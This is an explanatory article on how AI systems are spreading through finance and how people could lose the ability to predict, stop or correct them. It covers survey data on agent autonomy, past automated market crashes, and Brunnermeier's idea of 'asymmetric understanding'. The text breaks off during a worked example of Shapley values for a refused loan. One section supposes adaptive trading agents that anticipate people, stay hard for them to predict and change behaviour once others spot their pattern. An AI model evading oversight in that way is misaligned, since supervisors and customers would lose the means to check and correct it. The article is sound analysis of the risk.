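# Loss of human understanding and control of financial systems as AI takes over their operation

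## Which parts of finance do AI systems already run?

The financial system is the network of banks, funds, insurers, exchanges, payment firms and public authorities through which people save, borrow, pay one another and share risk. Computers have handled much of its routine work for decades, mostly by following rules that programmers wrote. Firms now also use artificial intelligence (AI), here meaning programs that learn their behaviour from data. Some firms have begun to let AI systems act as well as advise.

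If people keep delegating financial work to AI systems, they could lose the ability to explain, predict, stop or correct what the financial system does. Every program could do what its owner wanted and the market as a whole could still behave in a way that no one expected and no one could readily undo. The loss so far is easy to overstate, because finance was hard to follow long before AI and most of the AI systems that can act in it have narrow authority.

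### Rules, learned models and agents

Much financial software still consists of hand-written rules, such as "if the current account falls below £500, move £1,000 from savings". Anyone who can read the code can work out what each rule does, although thousands of them can interact in surprising ways.

A computer builds a learned model by adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit past data, such as the repayment records of a hundred thousand borrowers. The model usually produces only a score or a forecast, and a hand-written rule turns that into an action. Large language models (LLMs) are learned models trained mainly on text. A firm can use one as an AI agent, a system that takes actions with authority delegated by a person or firm. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* defines agentic AI by its capacity to take autonomous action towards specified goals. An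 agent given the goal of earning more interest on a company's spare cash might read the bank statements, compare rates and send a transfer instruction, even though no programmer specified those steps.

People control one of these programs if they can predict what it will do, stop it, correct it and hold someone answerable for its actions. Predicting it means knowing how it will respond to events, including rare ones, well enough to plan around it. Stopping it means halting it in time and without doing more harm than it was doing. Correcting it means changing its later behaviour and repairing what it has already done, for example by reversing a payment. Holding someone answerable means tracing an action to a person or firm that must explain it and, where necessary, pay for it.

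A firm or authority may have one of these abilities and lack another. An exchange can halt trading in a share without knowing why its price is falling. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, intends to use its "senior managers regime" to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing involving AI agents, according to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). A boss can be held responsible in this way for a system without being able to predict what it will do next.

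People can sometimes predict what a program will do without seeing how it works inside. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records discussions with banks and insurers in late 2025. Several participants said the traditional approach of tracing how a model turns inputs into outputs was untenable for increasingly complex AI. Some wanted to put more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes, though these may not amount to understanding the system.

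### The jobs and the machines that do them

Machines took over trading earlier and more completely than any other job in finance. On a typical electronic exchange, a matching program pairs the highest bid with the lowest offer, and when prices tie, it fills the earliest order first. Programs also place many of the orders. A pension fund selling two million shares will often use an execution algorithm, which splits the sale into small orders to avoid pushing the price down.

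Market makers, the firms that continuously offer both to buy and to sell, use software to reset their prices many times a second. A firm might bid £9.99 for a share and offer it at £10.01. It earns 2p each time it buys a share from one customer and sells it to another, but loses money if the price drops while it is holding the shares. Its profit therefore depends on how well it forecasts prices over the next few moments. Machine-learning models can make those forecasts, while hand-written rules limit how much the firm may hold. Some banks have also used reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns by trial and error to raise a numerical reward, to train programs that execute trades.

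LLMs are mostly used to summarise news and company reports rather than to place trades, though this may be changing. Large institutions told Hong Kong's securities regulator in July and August 2026 that they use agents for some trading-related activities, as well as for retrieving data, drafting text and writing software, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查* (2026).

Lenders have used statistical scores for decades. A model estimates the chance that an applicant will fail to repay, and the lender multiplies that chance by the amount owed and by the share it would lose in a default. A £10,000 loan with a 3% chance of default and a 60% loss if it defaults has an expected loss of £180, which the interest must cover. The lender then applies a written policy to approve the application, refuse it or refer it to a person. For credit cards and small personal loans, this whole process can run without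 human review. Human credit officers normally still decide on loans to large companies.

How much of this work AI does depends on what counts as AI use. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports on a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries by the research firm FT Longitude, with the software companies SAS and Microsoft. It found that 299 of the banks used AI in credit and risk decisions. That total includes conventional predictive models, and their use can range from a background score to an automatic refusal. Only 41% reported using agentic AI. More than three in four expected AI to make risk and credit decisions autonomously at scale by 2031, though this forecast warrants some caution because SAS and Microsoft sell the tools.

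A bank also has to manage its own cash, because depositors can often withdraw at once while borrowers repay over years. Its treasury department keeps cash and liquid bonds, which it can sell quickly without a large loss. The department borrows when the bank runs short and lends when it has money to spare. Rule-based programs add up the bank's position during the day and move money between accounts when balances reach set thresholds. Learned models can help forecast deposits and withdrawals. People generally still make the larger choices, such as how much to borrow and against what collateral.

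Payments run largely on fixed rules. When a customer sends money, the bank's software checks the balance, screens the people involved against sanctions lists and passes the instruction to a payment network. The banks then settle with one another, often across accounts at the central bank. Learned models matter most in fraud checks, because criminals change their methods faster than programmers can write rules against them. Banks use these models to score payments, then block the suspicious ones or hold them for review.

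Agents have begun to appear in this area too. *Agents of Change* (2026), a report by the technology industry body techUK, describes AI agents detecting fraud in live contact centres. For agents that make payments themselves, the evidence is limited to trials. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that applications to the regulator's testing programmes had risen by about half in a year and included several agentic payment pilots.

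Public authorities do the remaining jobs. Supervisors monitor financial firms and enforce the rules, and they have long used software to sift firms' reports and flag odd trades. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), the FCA is developing a "market first responder" agent to help it supervise around 9,000 small firms that report wholesale market transactions. The same article says the FCA is also developing tools to oversee 60,000 firms that come under its anti-money-laundering supervision in 2028. At central banks, officials set interest rates and decide on emergency loans to banks, using statistical models for some of the forecasts. Rule-following software keeps the settlement accounts.

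### How much authority firms give to agents

Older programs already run most of the financial system, and AI agents are new to it. Some of the most detailed evidence on what firms allow agents to do comes from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey of the subject by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, published on 26 October. The survey covered 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other providers, and 105 of them answered the full questionnaire, which contained the detailed questions about agents.

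Among all respondents, 86% used AI. Among the 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the breakdown by degree of autonomy. The numbers of firms in the table are calculated from the percentages, and a firm can appear in more than one row.

| Degree of autonomy | What the agent may do | Share of firms | Approximate number |
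|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Advise, while people decide and act | 80% | 84 |
| Action within set restrictions | Carry out actions under predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Conditional autonomy | Act, but with a person's approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Broad autonomy | Start and complete actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

Under conditional autonomy, a person must approve some actions before the system takes them (a "human in the loop"). Nearly half of the firms had agents that could act under preset rules.

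Office productivity and coding agents were the most common. About 16% of firms used agents to automate communication with customers, and 34% either did so or planned to within the coming year. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to in that time, to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. Much of what firms allow agents to do must therefore involve software and internal paperwork rather than customers' money. The 9% covers only agents, so it does not measure how much trading people still do by hand.

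Percentages of firms can also mislead because they ignore size. Two small brokers and two of the country's largest banks would produce the same 2%. The ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 43% of all reported systems and 62% of those that firms rated highly material, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). A policy change at a few of these institutions could alter how much is actually delegated to AI while barely changing the headline figures.

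Third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33% in 2024, and 53% of the highly material ones, up from 35%. The three largest providers of cloud services and computing power accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported with such providers. For model APIs, which let firms send requests to a model running on a supplier's machines, the top three providers accounted for 54% of relationships. The 79% and 54% figures count relationships, so they do not measure how much work each supplier handles.

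This reliance on outside suppliers affects how well firms can predict what their systems will do, as well as how hard a supplier would be to replace. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems built in-house, but only 24% did for third-party systems. For highly material third-party systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and contract terms, according to Legal 500. Most of the systems that firms consider most important are thus built by someone else, and relatively few firms understand them in technical depth.

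### Comparing the surveys

Reported adoption rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026. Actual adoption has surely grown too, but the size of the increase is less certain. The 2024 survey drew on 118 firms, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, and the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions have since changed. Participation in 2026 was voluntary, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), so firms with more AI to report may have been more likely to take part.

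The units also differ. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that 2% of AI *use cases* involved fully autonomous decisions, whereas the 2026 figure is the share of *firms* with broadly autonomous agents, also 2%. The matching figures are a coincidence and don't show that autonomy stayed the same.

The choice of firms to survey can affect estimates of AI adoption more than two years of technical change. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) cites an official survey in which 21% of finance and real estate firms were using AI in early 2025. Months earlier, three-quarters of respondents to the regulators' survey had said they used it. The official survey covers a broader category of firms, probably including many small businesses that wouldn't complete a central bank's questionnaire.

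International figures for agents have the same problem. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, draws on a survey of 628 financial institutions, technology vendors and authorities across 151 jurisdictions. Over half of the financial firms were experimenting with agents, and around 21% had gone beyond the pilot stage, according to *An eye on AI in financial services* by the law firm Burges Salmon. The law firm thinks these are probably mostly fintechs (young, technology-led companies) using products with built-in regulatory rules and risk limits.

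The British figure is 80% and the worldwide one little more than half, partly because the surveys sampled different firms. Firms with mature deployments are most likely to be heavy investors in advanced economies, and the Cambridge sample reaches well beyond those. Timing also contributes to the gap, since the British survey was open in July and the Cambridge report came out in April 2026. So does the threshold, because the British survey counts a firm as having deployed an agent even if its only agent helps programmers write code. Neither figure shows that agents run banking. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services*, most of the industry's AI uses are in back-office work such as software engineering and data management.

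Hong Kong's regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups and their 78 local licensed affiliates and found that 30% had adopted AI agents and another 25% were piloting them. The combined 55% is close to Cambridge's figure for firms that were at least experimenting.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit body, reported in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That is about 58% of all the firms surveyed, which is far above Britain's 2% but closer to the 46% of British firms whose agents may act within fixed restrictions. "Autonomy" covers both an agent that files a support ticket and an agent that trades, so surveys that do not separate the two are weak evidence about control.

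The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, assessed the use of agentic AI in the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee considers the deployment of agentic AI to be limited so far in systemically important functions, those whose failure could damage the wider system. It wants safeguards to develop in step with the authority that firms grant to AI.

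That judgement covers only agents at one moment, and officials do not expect it to hold indefinitely. Older algorithms and learned models remain deeply embedded in trading, credit and fraud control. Sarah Breeden, then the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that the risks were likely to increase, perhaps rapidly. *The Mills Review*, the FCA's examination of AI in retail finance published in July 2026, describes firms as already moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

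### Agents that work for customers

Surveys of financial firms don't count the AI agents that customers use themselves. So far, people mostly use AI for information. The Paypers reports that four in five less-experienced investors aged 18 to 40 have used it to help with investing. In a poll of 2,000 UK adults by the research company Attest, 11% of those under 45 sought financial advice from chatbots and 9% from human advisers, according to TechRadar's *Younger adults will consult AI before a financial advisor on money problems*.

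In the same poll, three-quarters of adults would let AI handle some financial tasks, but few would let an assistant move their savings or trade investments (Ingham, 2026, *Three-quarters of UK adults would let AI handle financial tasks*). The questions were hypothetical, and people's habits may change once a bank or phone maker offers them such a service. Reuters reported that Rusu expected consumer-facing applications to arrive "in earnest" early in 2026. The FCA now says agents can already compare products, manage payments and investments, and transact with other agents.

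Some financial institutions have restricted third-party automated access to customers' accounts, according to Business Quarter. These limits let banks stop outside agents, and may slow the spread of agents that could move deposits between banks faster than people would. Four British regulators, including the FCA, said on 30 October 2026 that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the legal duties of the organisation that deploys it. But the Financial Policy Committee sees unresolved questions about who is liable, and who compensates the customer, when an automated transaction goes wrong. Answering them in a particular case will require a bank to establish which system started the transaction, whom it represented and what authority that person or firm had given it.

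## What happened when earlier automated markets failed?

AI agents have not yet had enough authority to bring down a market, so most evidence on how automated markets fail comes from older, rule-based programs. Even those failures took officials from three months to more than a year to explain, and experts continued to dispute some of the explanations long afterwards.

### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

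In the 1980s many American pension funds adopted portfolio insurance, a trading rule under which a fund sold shares as prices fell and bought them back as prices rose, so that its total value would stop falling near a chosen floor. In a simple version, the fund keeps in shares three times the gap between its total value and the floor. A fund worth $100 million with a floor of $75 million has a gap of $25 million, so it holds $75 million in shares and the rest in cash. If share prices fall by 10%, the fund is worth $92.5 million and the gap shrinks to $17.5 million, so the fund may hold only $52.5 million in shares. It still has $67.5 million, so it must sell $15 million.

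Computers worked out how much to sell, and people usually placed the orders. They mostly sold stock-index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because this was quicker and cheaper than selling hundreds of different shares. The method works only if someone will buy at close to the last price. One fund could reasonably assume this, but by October 1987 funds with $60 billion to $90 billion of shares were following similar rules.

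US share prices fell by about 10% between Wednesday 14 and Friday 16 October. A presidential task force led by the banker Nicholas Brady later estimated that the rules had required the funds to sell at least $12 billion by then, and that they had sold less than $4 billion. The funds still had the rest to sell on Monday, and other investors who had guessed this tried to sell first. Futures dropped well below the value of the shares they tracked. Traders who profit from such gaps bought futures and sold shares, which spread the selling to the New York Stock Exchange. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, ended the day down 508 points, or 22.6%, its largest one-day percentage fall.

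The task force reported in January 1988 and put much of the blame on portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds. The economist Richard Roll objected that most of the world's large stock markets had fallen by more than 20% in October 1987, including many where hardly anyone used portfolio insurance. Portfolio insurance may therefore explain the speed of the fall in New York better than why prices fell at all. Economists had published the mathematics behind it, and each fund could work out what its own program would do, but nobody tracked how much all the funds together would have to sell.

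### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

By 2010 programs were placing many of the orders too. On 6 May, US share prices had been falling all day amid worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, an investment company, later named in news reports as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 "E-mini" contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These are futures on the S&P 500 index of large US companies, and the company was selling them to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. The program placing its orders was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the number traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.

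This account comes from a joint report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length.

A rule that ties sales to trading volume can speed up selling even when demand hasn't grown. Many of the first buyers were fast trading firms that didn't want to keep the contracts, so they resold them to one another. Suppose 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute. The algorithm would try to sell 1,800 in the next. If the firms' resales then raised volume to 60,000, the algorithm would try to sell 5,400, even though no new long-term buyer had appeared.

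The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28, buy orders for E-minis had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. The Dow had lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, and the crash briefly erased nearly $1 trillion of market value, according to UC Santa Cruz (2016).

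Some individual shares kept falling after the index had begun to recover. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) describes how shares in Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. Apple shares briefly traded at almost $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3 p.m., more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Exchanges later cancelled these trades. By 3:08 the E-mini was back near its earlier level.

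The fast traders' programs don't seem to have malfunctioned. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before, and found that the most active high-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern as prices fell. They and the slower market makers were too small to absorb the 75,000 contracts that one company wanted to sell. Their combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts.

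The regulators published preliminary findings on 18 May and final findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) reports that even the preliminary version used data on more than 19 billion traded shares and the best quotes for over 7,800 securities in every millisecond of the day.

### The dispute over the cause

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that several market participants rejected the official explanation soon after it appeared. Analysts also disagreed about what kind of orders the seller, Waddell & Reed, had used. The data company Nanex argued that the seller's algorithm had only posted offers and waited for buyers, which puts less pressure on prices than selling at whatever price is available. Two academics with access to Waddell & Reed's data found that about half the orders were of each kind.

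In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, the US government accused someone else, a London-based trader named Navinder Singh Sarao. He had used a program to place large sell orders that he never meant to complete, a practice known as spoofing. The program kept four to six of these orders at least three or four price steps above the best offer and moved them whenever the market moved. Other traders who saw the heavy selling interest might lower their own prices, and Sarao could profit from the change.

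According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), Sarao ran the program for more than four hours on 6 May and changed its orders over 81,000 times, while only 81 contracts traded. At their height, the orders made up 20% to 29% of all E-mini contracts on offer. Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million.

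Sarao admitted to contributing to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders, but this was not an admission that he caused the crash. The CFTC linked the imbalance to the loss of liquidity, and the loss of liquidity to the crash. The timing complicates the government's case, because Sarao's program cancelled its orders at 2:40 p.m. New York time, just before the steepest part of the fall.

The economist Aldrich, the law professor Grundfest and the astrophysicist Laughlin tested the government's theory on the full millisecond-by-millisecond record of E-mini orders. If Sarao's method could move the market that far, large orders placed well away from the current price should regularly come before price changes. They found little or no such relationship. They judged it "highly unlikely" that the spoofing had caused the crash and thought that Waddell & Reed's sale in an already unsettled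 market was enough to explain it. The government's experts had concluded from their own analyses that distant orders did have significant effects on prices.

The study also suggested another possible reason for the recovery. Reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 began arriving late around the time the crash started. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label those trades as late, and prices began to recover almost at once. Traders may have pulled back because they distrusted the data, then returned when the labels showed which reports were late. The five-second pause happened at nearly the same moment, so it is hard to tell which of the two helped. Aldrich and colleagues called their observations about the data preliminary.

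The evidence seems to favour the large sale as the main trigger but does not prove it. Kirilenko and colleagues' support for the official account is not fully independent, because that account drew on an early version of their study. Aldrich and colleagues showed that the account fits the data, but they could not rule out that some programs had been watching the distant orders and had reacted to Sarao's. People had written the rules for the trading algorithms running that day, but the outside researchers trying to explain the crash did not have the specifications.

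A crash may also have no single cause. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* compares modern markets to a nuclear power plant, whose parts affect one another in complicated ways, with little slack between them. In such a system, an ordinary order can set off a crash one day and do nothing on another.

### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost a large amount of money because of a fault in its software. The SEC's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the fault back nine years.

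One of Knight's programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It contained a feature called Power Peg, with a counter that stopped it once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. Without the counter, Power Peg would send orders indefinitely.

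In July 2012 Knight added a feature for a new stock exchange service and reused the software switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the program's eight servers but missed the eighth. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written rule requiring it.

When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth server, the switch turned on Power Peg, which responded to 212 small customer orders by sending out millions of its own. In 45 minutes, Knight traded more than 397 million shares in 154 companies. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 of the companies, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by over 10%.

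Knight's staff had several chances to prevent or limit this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Soon after the opening, senior employees saw a large position building up, but their monitoring screen did not show the limits that applied, lagged in busy markets and could not block orders. Knight then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off Power Peg on those servers too.

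The next day, Knight blamed newly installed software and estimated its loss at about $440 million, a figure many press accounts still use. The SEC put the loss at more than $460 million. Knight needed $400 million from outside investors within days, and merged with another trading firm the following year. It also paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the "market access rule", which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to exchanges.

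Knight Capital owned all the code that failed and its staff could read it, but they couldn't find the fault in 45 minutes of live trading.

### The US Treasury market on 15 October 2014

The US government borrows by selling Treasury securities, which trade in the deepest government bond market in the world. Traders usually quote a bond's yield, the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price. Yields fall when prices rise. Traders measure changes in yield in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

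At 8:30 a.m. on 15 October 2014, the US government published slightly disappointing figures for retail sales. The ten-year Treasury yield fell 11 basis points in 25 minutes, when a surprise of that size would normally have lowered it by about 2. Over the following hour, the number of orders waiting in the market fell sharply. Just after 9:33, with no further news, the yield dropped from 2.02% to 1.86% in about six minutes. Five minutes later it was back at 1.99%. Since 1998 the yield had moved further within a day on only three days, all after major policy announcements.

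Staff from five public bodies published their findings nine months later in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015). They had detailed records of orders and trades from the main electronic markets for that day and 16 comparison days. The records showed no giant order, obvious typing error or large change in what any group of investors held during those 12 minutes.

Firms that trade with their own money, almost entirely through automated programs, did more than half of the trading. Some of their programs kept acting as market makers, though for smaller amounts. Others bought aggressively as prices rose and sold as they fell. Banks kept trading but quoted less favourable prices, and at moments offered almost nothing for sale.

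The investigators also found that a burst of cancelled orders had slowed the futures exchange's computers. As prices rose, almost 15% of electronic trading in the ten-year security consisted of firms trading with themselves, compared with 5.6% on the other days. Some large sell orders in the futures market became visible just as prices turned. The investigators could not establish whether any of this had mattered, and they found no single cause.

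On the move's fifth anniversary, *From the Vault* (Liberty Street Economics, 2019), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, still described it as having happened "for no apparent reason".

### Recovery and repair

| Episode | How long it lasted | Time until the main official account | Agreement on the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash of 1987 | One day, after three days of falls | Under 3 months | Partial |
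| Flash Crash | About 35 minutes | Nearly 5 months | Disputed |
| Knight Capital | 45 minutes | More than 14 months | Clear |
| Treasury market | 12 minutes | 9 months | No single cause found |

These cases give considerable support to the view that the risk is manageable. The disruptions of 2010 and 2014 each ended within an hour. After the 1987 crash, the Dow took almost two years to regain its August peak, but no recession followed.

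Each episode also led to reforms. After the 1987 crash, US exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices fall too far. After the 2010 flash crash, they added pauses for individual shares. The SEC was designing those with the exchanges in May 2010, while it was still investigating what had gone wrong. Regulators can evidently limit the damage from a failure they don't yet understand. The Treasury episode exposed how little trading data the authorities normally saw, and since July 2017 brokers have had to report their Treasury trades.

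However, the repairs have tended to address only the last failure. The market access rule was already in force when Knight's software went wrong, and Knight's chief executive had signed the yearly certificate of compliance five months earlier. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market. According to the SEC, Knight made only the changes needed to prevent that exact problem from recurring.

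Quick recoveries were possible partly because little had changed for the companies or in the government's ability to pay its debts. In the 2008 financial crisis the losses were real. Banks had bundled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the repayments in layers, with the top layer losing money only after the lower ones were wiped out. They then bundled the riskier layers and divided those bundles into layers too. The top layers were safe only as long as borrowers in different places were unlikely to default together, and the rating agencies' models underestimated how likely that was. Buyers relied on the ratings, and so did regulators when they set how much capital banks needed. In August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds because it could no longer value some of what they held. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating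 in 2006, according to the 2011 report of the official US inquiry, whose members disagreed about the causes of the crisis. People had written the contracts and models without AI, and most of those who depended on them did not understand the risk.

### What investigators had to work with

Of the four cases, only Knight has an undisputed cause, and only there could investigators follow the fault through a single firm's code. They could date each mistake and say which check would have caught it. For the Flash Crash, regulators could describe the seller's algorithm in one sentence, but outside researchers had to infer from trading records what everyone else's programs were doing. Investigators of the Treasury episode had excellent records of orders and trades but could not determine from them why prices had moved.

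Learned trading systems would leave the same records of orders and trades, but the systems might not contain a rule as readable as "sell 9% of the last minute's volume". Investigators could still run a saved copy of a system on the day's data and change one input at a time to see how its orders changed, but they would need the exact version that was running and everything it had received. Explaining a market-wide crash would be harder, because they would need the same from many competing firms and would have to work out how the systems had reacted to one another.

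## Can people understand the decisions these systems make?

Whether people understand an AI system depends partly on what they need to know about it. For example, rerunning a saved copy of a trading program may be enough to explain its past trades but not help predict what it will do when a large bank fails.

Few customers know how their bank works, but they can rely on auditors, supervisors and courts that each understand part of it. The economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) argues that AI agents could disrupt this arrangement, because they may learn to anticipate people's actions but remain hard for people to predict. Prices would become harder to interpret, and central banks would be at a disadvantage against the traders they try to influence. His theoretical paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, was written for the August 2026 Jackson Hole conference of central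 bankers and economists. To prepare, he recommends blunter rules and separate markets where people can still trade if the AI-dominated ones fail. He presents this scenario as a speculative bad case and thinks AI's advantages for finance probably outweigh the risks.

### A definition of understanding

Brunnermeier defines understanding relative to a question. People understand something if no correct, deeper account would change the answer they draw from their picture of the world, even if that picture leaves out almost everything.

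The question has to specify the quantity to be found (*a*), the set of changes in circumstances under which the answer must still hold (*I*), and how large an error is acceptable (*ε*). Call the picture *M* and any correct, more detailed version of it *M′*. Then *M* amounts to understanding if

|*a*(*M*, *i*) − *a*(*M′*, *i*)| ≤ *ε*, for every correct *M′* and every change *i* in *I*.

In words, adding correct detail never moves the answer by more than the acceptable error, whichever of the listed changes occurs.

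Suppose a bank wants to know what share of its mortgage borrowers will default next year if interest rates rise by one percentage point, and can accept an error of half a point. Its simple model uses only incomes and monthly payments, and predicts 2.1%. A correct model that also included savings and family circumstances would predict 2.3%. This 0.2-point difference is acceptable, and if no other correct detail would make a larger difference, the bank understands the question. Now suppose the bank also wants an answer for a recession in which unemployment doubles. The simple model predicts 3% and the detailed one 5%. The bank does not understand this wider question, because the 2-point difference is more than the error it can accept.

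Brunnermeier acknowledges that this test can reveal a lack of understanding but can never prove understanding, because a correct deeper account might still overturn the answer. This is awkward for a supervisor, who would have to judge whether a bank understands its AI system without having that deeper account.

Brunnermeier's main example of understanding something without knowing its mechanism is aspirin. It went on sale in 1899, and doctors learned its effects from patients and statistics. Scientists did not explain how it worked until 1971, and he says the explanation did not change how doctors prescribed it. That is truer of headaches than of heart disease, because knowing the mechanism later helped doctors choose low doses to prevent clots. The example still fits the definition, because whether aspirin relieves pain and what dose prevents a heart attack are different questions.

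Brunnermeier uses the term "societal understanding" for knowledge that people hold jointly. Hardly any patients had checked the evidence on aspirin themselves, for example, but they trusted doctors, who trusted researchers and medical journals. Societal understanding requires that at least one person understands each part, and that institutions can judge those people's performance, notice when something goes wrong and impose consequences. By this standard, society doesn't understand a mathematical proof that a computer has checked but no mathematician can absorb, even though the proof is correct.

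### When one side understands the other better

Economists have long studied deals in which one side knows more than the other. The seller of a used car, for example, may know that the gearbox is worn when the buyer does not. The buyer can still ask about it, pay for an inspection or demand a warranty, because both know what a worn gearbox is. Similarly, two bond traders may disagree about whether the central bank will raise interest rates next month, but each knows what the other means by a rise.

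Brunnermeier uses the term "asymmetric understanding" for a situation in which one side can anticipate how the other will respond to events, while the other side's best available account of the first is systematically wrong. More information would not close this gap. An AI trading firm could give a competitor every number inside its model and a full record of its trades, and the competitor might still be unable to work out what the model would do next. Audits lose some of their value for the same reason. An employer who audits a human trader can usually interpret the findings, but may not be able to interpret the findings of an audit of an AI system.

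Brunnermeier illustrates the idea with the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played the Korean champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that professional commentators took it for a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win. AlphaGo had evaluated the position better than the experts, an asymmetry that disappeared once the commentators worked out the move's logic.

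Strange moves are easier to judge in Go than in finance, because the rules of Go never change and every game ends with a clear winner. A trader who notices a strange order may never find out whether it was brilliant, mistaken or lucky. A system that is better than people overall can also still be weak in some situations. Lee Sedol won the fourth game of his match against AlphaGo after playing a move that the program had rated as very unlikely.

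An AI system can be opaque without understanding people better than they understand it. A program that trades erratically is hard for anyone to understand, but it understands other traders no better than they understand it. Two AI traders can also be equally unable to understand each other. For seven decades no one knew how aspirin worked, yet people could rely on it because its effects were stable and it did not adapt to what doctors believed about it. Opacity leads to asymmetric understanding only if the system anticipates people and its behaviour changes in ways that make its past results an unreliable guide.

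People can judge many financial models by their results without understanding how the models work. A bank can judge a fraud detector by how many frauds it catches and how many honest payments it blocks, so long as the model stays the same and criminals do not change their methods too quickly. A trading agent that changes its behaviour when others spot its pattern would be much harder to judge this way.

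Brunnermeier gives reasons to expect some AI agents to gain such an advantage over people. LLMs learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including speeches and minutes in which institutions explain themselves. Systems that learn by trial and error can find strategies that no person has shown them. He notes, however, that people keep local and private knowledge that the training data may lack. His arguments make the asymmetry plausible, but he does not measure it in any working financial system.

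### One refused loan

Many learned models, including LLMs, are neural networks, which pass numbers through many layers of simple calculations. Engineers can record every step, but according to Brunnermeier, they often cannot turn those records into a faithful account of why the model reached a complex decision. They can get partial answers in several ways.

Suppose an American lender uses a machine-learning model to estimate each applicant's chance of default, and refuses anyone at 8% or above. To keep the arithmetic short, the model uses only how much the applicant owes and how long they have been in their current job. One applicant owes $12,000 and started a new job six months ago. The model estimates a 12% chance of default, so the lender refuses the loan.

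The simplest evidence about a decision is the record of the system's inputs and output. It would reveal a clerical error, such as listing a debt as unpaid when the applicant had already repaid it. But it doesn't show how much each fact affected the decision.

Feature attribution divides responsibility for a result among the inputs. A common version, Shapley values, uses a rule from game theory for sharing a joint profit. The lender chooses a person to compare the applicant with, in this example a typical applicant who owes $4,000 and has been in the same job for five years. It then runs the model on every combination of the two people's details.

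| Existing debt | Five years in the job | Six months in the job |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 4% | 5% |
| $12,000 | 6% | 12% |

The refused applicant's estimate is 8 points higher than the typical applicant's. Raising the debt adds 2 points for someone with a long-held job and 7 points for someone with a new one, an average of 4.5. Shortening the time in the job adds 1 point at the lower debt and 6 at the higher, an average of 3.5. The two averages add up to the full 8 points.

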